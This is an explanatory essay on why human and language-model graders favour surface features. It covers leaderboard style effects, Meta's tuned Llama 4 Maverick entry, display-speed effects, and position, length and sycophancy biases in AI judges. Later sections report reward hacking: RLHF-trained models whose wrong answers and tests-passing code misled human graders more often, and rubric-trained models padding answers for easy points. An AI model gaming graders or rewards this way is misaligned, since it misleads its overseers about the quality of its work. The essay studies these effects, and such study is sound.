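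Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to its description of its public dataset. In August 2025, Arena switched the default search ranking back to the formula without style control because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. That entry implies style control was already the default for ordinary chat.

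The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, describes another leaderboard, based on comparisons offered to people during their ordinary chats. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often answered without Markdown, the simple code that marks headings, lists and bold text, and they tended to rank lower. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth. The voters were not necessarily mistaken, because a long answer in plain text can be harder to use. But the missing Markdown affected a ranking that many readers would take as a measure of the model's ability.

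### The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick

A developer who knows what voters like can produce more of it. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, then called LMArena. This experimental version was different from the one people could download. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

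Users noticed the difference, and LMArena responded within days by releasing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, with prompts, answers and votes. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Digital Watch says the public version's answers lacked this expressive style.

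In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as LMArena expected. The name on the leaderboard did include "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta described the version as "optimized for conversationality".

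LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AINews. The experimental version is still among the top ten in a ranking without style control in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, based on votes released in July 2025.

The gap between the two versions suggests that formatting affects votes, but it doesn't measure that effect. Meta may have changed much more than the style, and some voters may have enjoyed a livelier chatbot without thinking it more accurate. The gap does show that a high leaderboard rank can depend on tuning that the released model lacks.

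LMArena said at the time that it would update its policies. The April 2026 version, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires developers who want a score listed before general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Developers may still test several variants anonymously before release, so they can pick the one whose style voters like best.

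### The same text, shown in two ways

Unlike formatting, the way text arrives on the screen is not part of an answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied its effect on compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors normally see the answers of two anonymous models streamed, meaning that the text appears as the models write it.

In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the software randomly chose whether to generate a fresh answer or replay a stored one. The programmers meant to release stored answers in about fifteen pieces, with short pauses, so that they would look like fresh ones, but a fault cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds and filled its side of the screen almost at once, while the median fresh answer took 4.3 seconds.

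Chen and colleagues identified 11,699 answers that could have been either fresh or replayed, and 65% of them were replays. In the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replay and a fresh answer, the replay won 22% of the time. When only answers to the same prompt were compared, across 1,005 votes, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, give or take about 9. For comparison, on the same site an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival was 13.9 points more likely to win.

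Many stored texts had also been shown to earlier visitors as fresh answers, so Chen and colleagues could compare votes on the same words. The 265 texts compared won an average of 57% of their votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. The software didn't assign the two displays of each text at random, but differences in wording can't explain the gap, and the random draw makes differences between visitors an unlikely explanation.

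Voters could also attach labels to their choice. For the same text, they were 23 points less likely to call a replay complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. They may have picked these labels to justify a choice they had already made, so the labels don't prove that the display changed anyone's beliefs about a particular fact. But a developer who read them as reports on the text would look for errors and omissions that the display had suggested.

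Part of the penalty for replayed answers, which appeared instantly, came from the contrast with an answer still being written. Visitors could also give a thumbs-up to a single answer, and 5.6% of answers received one when both were fresh. The rate for replays was 3.0 percentage points lower than this when the other answer was fresh, and still 1.4 points lower when both were replays and so equally fast.

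The prompts were unusual because the software could replay an answer only when someone repeated a question. The ten most frequent prompts made up 62% of the eligible answers, and many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. Excluding the prompt with the most votes changed the result little. However, many of the site's users are students, and paid graders working on new and difficult questions might give less attention to how an answer appears.

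### Effort, reading or a meaningless cue

The site's designers had expected faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable, but the opposite happened. Visitors may have taken the display as a sign of effort. In experiments that Ryan Buell and Michael Norton published in 2011, people valued a travel website more when they watched it search than when the same results appeared at once. Buell and Norton called this the labour illusion. An instant answer may look like a stock reply.

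If people take a longer wait as a sign of more effort, slower answers should win more votes. Scale AI found that people preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggested that people associated the wait with deeper thinking. But the evidence was correlational, and slower answers may be better in ways that Scale AI's formula did not include.

Chen and colleagues had a better test, because busy servers delayed some streamed answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Across about 80,000 votes, doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points, so any benefit from waiting was small at most. But doubling the wait made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a follow-up question.

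This result weighs against the idea that longer waits improve people's judgments, but not against the labour illusion itself. Once Buell and Norton's participants could see the website working, waiting longer didn't make them value the service more either. The time before an answer starts may have a different effect. In a laboratory study by Tan and colleagues (2026), people rated a chatbot's answers as less thoughtful when the first word appeared after 2 seconds than after 9 or 20.

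Another explanation is that people read along when text streams at a comfortable pace but skim when it appears all at once. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a small effect of this kind with AI writing tools. People gave the highest quality ratings to text that appeared slightly faster than average reading speed, which was also the pace they found most comfortable. On compar:IA, the penalty for replays was 48 points for long answers and 19 for short ones, which fits this explanation because there is little to skim in a short answer. However, these estimates are imprecise, and a test found no clear steady trend in the penalty with expected length.

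Both explanations are compatible with the prediction that graders give no weight to a cue unrelated to quality, though the result seems to contradict it because the display differed while the text was identical. If visitors skim instant answers, the display has changed how much they read, and they are judging less of the text. If they take instant answers for stock replies, they may be using a cue that has been reliable elsewhere, as the validity prediction allows. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment in which customers took unusually fast replies as a sign that they were still talking to a chatbot that had just failed to understand them.

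That defence could explain away almost any result unless separate evidence shows that the people who penalise instant answers have learned from experience that such answers are worse. Chen and colleagues did not measure this.

A preference for one side of the screen is harder to explain as a cue learned elsewhere. In May 2026, Arena reported that voters favoured the model on the left in a new kind of comparison, which interrupted some users' ordinary chats with one model, and it added a term to its ranking formula to correct for this. De Langis and colleagues found no such preference among the paid workers in PreferRead. Some of Arena's users may have clicked on the left-hand answer without reading either one, perhaps to get back to their conversations. If so, their votes would not count against the neutral-cue prediction. Arena did not report how large the bias was or which users showed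 it.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether people penalize answers that arrive in a burst because they infer less effort or because they skim them. Everyone would wait the same time for the same answer, but some would see it appear at a readable pace and others would see most of it arrive in a final burst. Half of each group would learn that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. This information should shrink the penalty for the burst if people are inferring effort, but make little difference if they are skimming. Questions about the end of each answer would show who had read it. If the penalty persisted among people who knew the pace didn't reflect the model's work and had read both versions equally well, that would be strong evidence against the neutral-cue prediction.

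## Language models as graders

The theory can still apply to language models, because they can do only a limited amount of computation before giving a verdict. A language model processes every word of the answers it grades, so it can't skim the end of a poor answer as the PreferRead workers did. But checking a claim takes more than reading it. To find out whether a calculation is right, the model has to work through it. A model that answers at once can use only the computation it performs while processing the text. A model that writes out its reasoning first can do more, but the developer pays for the extra text.

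The theory's account of payoffs applies less easily to language models. A person may earn a bonus for a correct verdict and loses time by working longer, while a model gains and loses nothing when it grades. Instead, the developer trades accuracy against effort by deciding how much reasoning to pay for. Training could also build that trade-off into a model, for example by rewarding correct verdicts and penalising long reasoning.

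### Why a model might simplify

A model grader could rely on surface features because it learned to do so from human grades. If people favoured tidy answers, a model trained on their choices may favour them too, even when it could easily check the facts. It may also do too little computation before its verdict to assess anything harder. The prompt could also be responsible, since a request for one overall verdict does not specify how to weigh accuracy against clarity, and the model's balance may differ from the one the developer wanted.

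These explanations predict different results when researchers change how long a model reasons, the stakes stated in the prompt, or the amount of detail in the rubric (the written grading criteria).

| Source of the simplification | Longer reasoning | Higher stakes in the prompt | More detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases learned from human grades | Little change | Little change | Some improvement if the rubric names the bias |
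| Too little computation | Smaller bias | Smaller bias only if the model then reasons longer | Smaller bias if the rubric shows where to look |
| A request for one overall verdict | Little change | Little change | Smaller bias |

A model can have all three problems at once. Longer reasoning might also help it correct a learned habit, so an improvement wouldn't prove that a shortage of computation had been the problem. A bias that persists despite long reasoning is more informative, because such a shortage can't easily explain it.

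### Surface features that models overvalue

Zheng and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of chatbots as graders. They found that strong models matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, according to Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* Zheng and colleagues also described three biases towards certain answers: those in a particular position, longer ones and the grader's own.

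*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared later models' preferences with people's on the same pairs of answers. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had been rewritten, so quirks of the rewriting were less likely to explain a preference. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The model graders were four reward models and three prompted chatbots: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

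The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. When one version had a list, they chose it 89.5% of the time. People usually preferred the list too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The prompted chatbots disagreed with people most on length and vagueness.

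Some of these preferences also appeared, but more weakly, in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, graders chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

Part of the gap between people and reward models may come from counting which answer scores higher and ignoring by how much. Suppose a reward model learns from pairs that differ only in jargon, and graders chose the jargon in 54.4% of them. The best-fitting difference in score is ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. Even this slight advantage makes the answer with jargon win every comparison between otherwise equal answers, while a majority of three such graders would pick it only 57% of the time. This can't explain the whole gap, because people and reward models disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs, which suggests that the people in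 the study mostly preferred the plain version.

Fein and colleagues, who found that five reward models penalised hedging, also tested those models for sycophancy. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it gave the right answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models now favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because each model had already ranked the right answer first.

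Some of the effect may not be sycophancy, however. When the user suggested the right answer, the oldest reward model favoured it only 60% of the time, although it had previously got all of these questions right. Any suggestion, right or wrong, seems to have disrupted its scoring. The best of the newer models favoured a correct suggestion more than 99% of the time, but it also favoured a wrong one 58% of the time.

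Fein and colleagues also found that reward models scored text partly by how closely it resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists further biases, such as favouring redundant blank space and invented supporting details.

Reward models normally give a score without writing any reasoning. Their biases could therefore come from human grades, from too little computation, or from both.

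### Many features, one verdict

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models combine separate features into one verdict, using 21 models and 50,013 pairs of answers. Each model gave an overall verdict and also compared the answers on 87 features, such as clarity, correctness and detail. It judged each feature separately, with the answers in both orders, which made 174 questions per pair.

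Two models that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the feature comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. These figures leave out two models with severe position bias and count only comparisons where each model gave the same judgment in both answer orders. In one example about home workouts, 19 models split 8 to 11 on which answer was better, but all 19 rated one answer more specific, and all 18 that were consistent on insightfulness rated the other more insightful.

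Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave each feature with the formula

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

where d_k records which answer the model thought had more of feature k, w_k is the weight on that feature and b is a constant. This is policy capturing applied to a model. One model's weights were very similar when estimated from different halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99. The weights of two different models had an average correlation of 0.61. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

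When two models picked different winners, they agreed much less often on the features that take the most checking. They agreed 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, compared with 91.5% on harmfulness. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that workers agreed more about refusals than about factual errors. But the models agreed 89.2% of the time on which answer contained more hallucinations, and finding an invented claim should take about as much checking as finding a false one, so the effort of checking can't fully explain where models disagree.

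Cao and colleagues then kept each model's feature comparisons and fitted new weights to the verdicts in each dataset. Agreement with those verdicts rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs not used in the fitting, and all 21 models improved. The models' answers about separate features contained useful information that the models had not used well in their overall verdicts. This supports the third explanation, but a model that answers 174 questions also does far more computation than one that answers a single question. Many of the datasets' verdicts are also preferences, so closer agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

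Cao and colleagues gave four models a rubric listing six important features and compared the results with fitted weights on the same six. The fitted weights agreed with the datasets' verdicts better than the rubric did for three models and about equally well for the fourth. For one small model, the rubric improved agreement but moved the model's weights further from those that best fitted the verdicts, so naming a criterion doesn't determine how much it counts.

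Instructions can also fail to remove a bias they specifically address. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's model Gemma compared answers using guidance from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The guidance discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. A learned bias explains this better than a vague prompt does.

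Rubrics can work well when they are specific. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen 3 4B, a detailed rubric for safety questions that defined a correct refusal and penalised needless ones. The rubric raised the model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning without it raised accuracy only to 87.7%.

### Longer reasoning

Language models may favour surface features because checking an answer takes too much computation. The closest test of this explanation is to switch a model's written reasoning on and off, which changes how much computation it can do before its verdict but not its training or the answers it judges. If the explanation is right, reasoning should reduce the bias towards surface features.

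Jayarao and colleagues made this comparison with three small Qwen 3 models, and the table shows results for the largest. Every row after the first shows how consistent that model's verdicts were when the researchers introduced a possible source of bias. For instance, they tested for a bias towards length by having another model pad the worse answer.

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
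| Accuracy on hard chat pairs | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Padding the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Claiming that 90% of people favour one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming the supposed author of an answer | 91.2% | 93.2% |

Reasoning increased computation by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.5, so the gains did not require much more work. But reasoning did not help in every case. On the hard chat pairs, naming a supposed author affected the model slightly more when it reasoned. Reasoning is also of little use to a grader that can't check the answers. The smallest model scored 44.5% on those pairs without reasoning and 46.6% with it, both below chance.

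Reading a verdict too early can also make a model look more biased than it is. To save money, some evaluation software reads only the verdict the model is most likely to begin with, before it has written anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs of answers on which a model would not have begun with a verdict. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the early reading on 89.7% of the pairs, but reversed the verdict the model gave after writing on only 47.5%. This fits the computation explanation, although the model would not have given the early reading as a verdict on its own.

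Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave stronger models a harder task in *Tampered ML*. They took experiment plans from published machine learning papers and used a model to add one flaw to each, such as letting information from the test data leak into the method. A typical plan was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed about 2% of it. The grader compared the two versions of each plan twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it picked the sounder one both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the 1,858 pairs. A review by people with graduate training suggested that about 86% of the pairs contained a real and important flaw.

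On a sample of 1,000 pairs, every model whose reasoning effort the researchers varied became more accurate with more reasoning, though the gains shrank at higher levels. Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most of the other models at their best.

The language models' mistakes looked like substitution. They often favoured the flawed plan because it was more specific, disclosed more about its procedure or followed common practice. But in many cases they had noticed the flaw and dismissed it. The grading model doesn't predict that graders who have done much of the checking will still give these cues too much weight.

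On 896 of the harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer such mistakes when told that one plan contained a deliberate flaw, and fewer still when told the type of flaw. The models could therefore find many flaws that they missed or excused when asked only which plan was sounder. Most real graders can't be given this help, because nobody knows beforehand what is wrong with an answer.

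Other experiments found no benefit from longer reasoning. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 management decisions designed to reveal six biases found in people, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias), the reasoning models' bias averaged 0.03 higher than that of comparable models without reasoning, but the difference was not statistically reliable. No model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned more.

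However, the study covered only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of only 620 at that limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. The task also differed from grading because a grader who reasons longer may find an error that decides the grade, while these decisions contained no error to find. Asking the models to repeat the numbers in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five relevant questions, but the reduction was small and could have been due to chance.

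*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a series of two-option dilemmas and varied its effort setting. The model's tendency to choose an option by its position did not change. This is a weak test too, since the model wrote no reasoning at the two lowest settings and reasoned on only about a fifth of the prompts at the highest.

The results best support the computation explanation when a grader can find a specific error by working through the answers. When working through them can't reveal such an error, the results give less reason to expect that longer reasoning will remove a preference.

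### Higher stakes

Wu, Ren and colleagues tested whether people and models respond to stakes in the same way in *Resource-rational moral judgment* (2024). In one scenario, a doctor could treat the first patient in line or one with more severe symptoms. In the high-stakes version, every patient was more seriously ill, but the differences between them stayed the same. In the other scenario, a stranger offered a man either $50,000 or $5 million to paint his neighbours' doors without asking them. Working out the consequences, or what the neighbours would accept, takes more thought than following the usual rule.

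The 200 human participants were more willing to break the rule when the stakes were high. Their rating for treating the first patient first, on a scale of 1 to 7, fell from 5.6 when the stakes were low to 4.0 when the stakes were high. GPT-4's rating fell only from 7.0 to 6.5, and it always chose the first patient when asked whom the doctor should treat. The stakes had no reliable effect on GPT-3.5 in either scenario. Mixtral 8x7B became more willing to accept the $5 million but did not respond to the stakes in the medical scenario.

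The study shows that people's judgements changed with the stakes, but it doesn't directly show that they thought harder. Wu and colleagues inferred the kind of reasoning from the answers. A person might also break the rule for a seriously ill patient because the benefit is more obvious, without thinking harder.

The three models are also old, and none of the tasks involved grading. Researchers could tell a current model that an error would be either trivial or very harmful, and measure whether it writes more reasoning before its verdict and catches more errors when the harm would be greater. If the stakes changed its verdicts but not the amount of reasoning, the model would not be doing the extra work that the stakes prediction describes.

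### The order of the answers

Position bias is the hardest case for the theory, because the neutral-cue prediction implies that graders will ignore the order of the answers when it is chosen at random. The PreferRead workers ignored it on average, but many models do not.

Suppose a grader sees the better answer as ahead by q and adds b to whichever answer comes first. If each answer is equally likely to come first, the logistic formula gives the grader's accuracy as

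$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(q+b)+\sigma(q-b)\big]$$

When q is 0, accuracy is 50% whatever b is, so using position to break a tie is harmless. When q is 1, accuracy is 73% without position bias, 69% if b is 1 and 55% if b is 3. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap in quality between two answers strongly affected position bias, so some position bias may be tie-breaking.

The results from *Tampered ML* are harder to excuse. Even at its maximum reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound plan in one order but not the other on 871 of the 1,858 pairs, or 47%. The figure was 23% for Opus 4.7 and 14% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model was right in only one order, the sound plan had usually come first. In 92% of Opus 4.6's correct verdicts on these pairs, its reasoning identified the planted flaw and explained why it mattered, so it had not simply guessed. It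 could find the flaw but chose the flawed plan when the order changed.

Ebadian and colleagues had removed many easy pairs, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary answers. They have no clear explanation for the effect, but suggest that reading the flawed plan first changes how a model judges the sound one. Even when models were right in both orders, several wrote more and reported less confidence when the sound plan came second.

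The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted how often three models stuck to one position when the researchers swapped two summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o mini chose the second in 273 cases and the first in 27. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the second in 68 cases and the first in 38.

Grading one answer at a time avoids this problem but creates others. Models tested by Ebadian and colleagues were 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they scored each plan separately than when they judged two together. The order in which a rubric lists the scores can also affect the grade. Xu and colleagues had six models score single answers from 1 to 5, and varied the order so that each score appeared equally often in every place. An unbiased grader would choose each place 20% of the time. On one set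 of summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time. Changing the order of the scores changed which answer ranked highest for 15% to 41% of prompts.

Reward models also have position biases. Fein and colleagues moved the right answer around a list of options and found deviations of 2 to 28% across positions.

Developers often try to cancel position bias by asking a model to judge each pair of answers in both orders. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), this made three models 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points less accurate on pairs designed to mislead graders. On those pairs, asking a model to reason before giving its verdict was the best single method for three of the models.

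None of the three explanations accounts for position bias well. Reasoning reduced the bias in a small Qwen model, but it remained strong in Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Scoring answers separately only moved the problem. A defender of the theory could say that order must have predicted quality somewhere in the models' training data. This would need evidence, and it is less plausible because different models lean in opposite directions.

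### Errors that graders share

Developers often combine the verdicts of several models, but this helps little if the models make the same errors. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe such errors with a model that, in simplified form, is

$$x_j = a_j Q + b_j C + e_j$$

where x_j is the score from grader j, Q is the true quality of the answer, C is another influence that several graders share, such as its length or style, and e_j is the grader's own error.

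Suppose Q, C and e_j all vary equally and independently, with a = 1 and b = 0.8 for every grader. One grader's scores correlate with true quality at 0.62. Averaging ten graders raises the correlation to 0.76, and adding more graders cannot raise it above 0.78. Without the shared influence, ten graders would reach 0.95.

Zhao and colleagues' method estimates the shared influences from correlations among the graders' scores, without knowing the right answers. Across 12 public datasets, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores, which is indirect evidence that shared errors matter. By default, the method assumes that the strongest influence common to all graders is quality. If every grader responded more to style than to accuracy, its quality estimates would mainly reflect style. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when that assumption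 is doubtful, but people may have the same bias.

People and language models make some similar mistakes as graders. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which invented references and rich formatting swayed both. The models may have learned this from human grades. Or people and models could each have come to rely on references separately, because references take effort to check and have usually been a sign of a good answer. The similarity alone doesn't show which happened, or that either kind of grader is balancing accuracy against effort.

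Researchers could help separate these possibilities by training two copies of the same model, one on grades from people who had the sources beside each claim and the other on grades from people who did not. If the second copy relied more on references than the first when both did the same amount of reasoning, its bias would have come from the grades.

The differences between people and models are also informative. The prompted chatbots, for example, favored sycophancy more than people did. Models also differ from one another in how they judge length. When *Judging the Judges* added filler to answers, three models preferred the longer version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Human grades could still have contributed to all of these preferences, because developers use different data and some deliberately train their models not to favor length.

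Human grades are a less likely source of position bias in language models. Copying the Arena voters who favoured the left-hand model would not explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always leaned towards the second summary.

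## Training on simplified grades, and attempts to correct for them

A cue can lose its validity once developers train a model on grades that relied on it. For example, longer answers may be better on average when a company collects its first comparisons, but a chatbot trained on those comparisons may learn to write more without improving its answers. Graders who still rely on length would then favor longer answers that are no better.

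### How training breaks a cue

In the worked example for the grading model, differences in length had a 0.3 correlation with differences in quality. Padding every answer by the same amount would leave this correlation unchanged, because a comparison depends only on the difference between two answers. The padding would still help the trained model beat models that don't pad, for instance on a public leaderboard.

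Uneven padding makes length a worse cue even among the trained model's own answers. If the padding is unrelated to quality and varies 1.5 times as much as length did before, the correlation between length and quality falls to 0.17, and a grader who goes by length is right 55% of the time instead of 60%. If the model instead pads its weak answers most, adding half a standard deviation of length for each standard deviation that quality drops, the correlation becomes about −0.2. At a correlation of −0.2, the same grader is right only 43.6% of the time.

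The cues most at risk of being gamed are those that graders can easily see and a model can easily fake, such as a web link. Graders can also quickly check whether the linked page contains the quoted sentence, but a model can pass that check only by finding a real source, so training on it is safer.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives a related account called the proxy compression hypothesis. Reward hacking means raising a training score without doing what the developer wanted. The survey writes the score as e = C(z), where z is everything that matters about an answer and C compresses it into one number. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and an invented argument that resembles one, can then get the same score. Some features, such as length and deferential formatting, still affect the score when subtler qualities are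 lost. Training increases these "survivor features" because adding them is easier than improving the model's reasoning.

The survey says these qualities survive because they are easy to measure. The grading model predicts, more specifically, that which qualities survive should change if checking becomes easier or a correct verdict becomes more valuable. The survey also calls reward hacking an inevitable result of training on compressed rewards. That is too strong, because training can improve a quality that the reward leaves out if the things it does reward depend on that quality.

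### Answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In a reading task, a small language model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. In a programming task, another small model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy separately from approval.

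The researchers ran the reading experiment with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human grades to train a reward model, so they imitated what graders do. People in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, and the researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

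Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups saw work from the models before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training | Verdicts that were mistaken, before training | After training |
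|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract says false approvals rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, which are percentage-point increases. In relative terms, people approved about 60% more of the wrong answers than before. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy barely changed.

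Graders did not become less careful. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a person reading at an ordinary pace finishes roughly a fifth of that in three minutes, so most readers had to judge the argument without reading most of the story.

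In the programming task, training made passing a few simple tests a less reliable cue that a program was correct. Wrong programs typically failed the first test a grader wrote before training, but afterward they could pass all three to five of the grader's tests. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, but the grader caught the error only in the original model's program.

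Training also made the programs harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Graders who could no longer follow the code relied more on their tests, which the model had become good at passing. This fits the cost and substitution predictions, though the evidence comes from examples and graders' comments. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less.

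### Faults in the reading experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (2025) tried to build on this work and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the software cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and for 86% to 88% of the examples it was not. The reward models scored each argument without any of the story, given only the question and the two possible answers.

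The model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward could not favour it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Arena-based reward, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement depended on having the story. In their rerun of the original setup, the reward had risen while accuracy fell. This didn't happen when they cut the story from the new setup, so the pattern evidently depended on more than the missing text.

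Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real graders work with limited information too. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentioned it and that a developer would normally treat such limits as bugs.

The human judgements are still valid. The freelancers could read the whole story, and they approved more wrong answers from the trained models than from the original one. But the faults undermine the claim that standard RLHF caused the increase. A reward model without the story is like a grader who never opens the source, so the reading experiment shows what can happen when the reward doesn't depend on correctness at all. In ordinary training, graders catch at least some errors, so the effect would probably be smaller.

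The programming result is less affected, because its reward came from running the program. But the software also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that graders found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model without the limits.

The researchers also did not ask people to judge the answers from their corrected reading experiment. The new model was still wrong 28% of the time, and its wrong answers might be more convincing than those it gave before training. But accuracy rose by 23 points even though votes on Arena are a poor measure of reading comprehension. This is evidence against the idea that training on an imperfect reward must end in reward hacking.

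### Checklists and easy points

Developers can make a reward less vague by replacing one overall grade with a checklist, or rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this can go wrong even when the grader checks every item. In the usual method, a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Leaving aside criteria that subtract points, this is

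$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is the criterion's weight. With equal weights, recognising an emergency earns as much as reminding the patient to drink water, which takes the model far less skill.

After this kind of training on medical questions, the small model Qwen3-4B's score on the checklist criteria in a medical test rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written and the training had not used. These criteria concern whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

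A language model applied the doctors' criteria, so the scores are not clinical judgements. But two models from different families compared the answers without a checklist and also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

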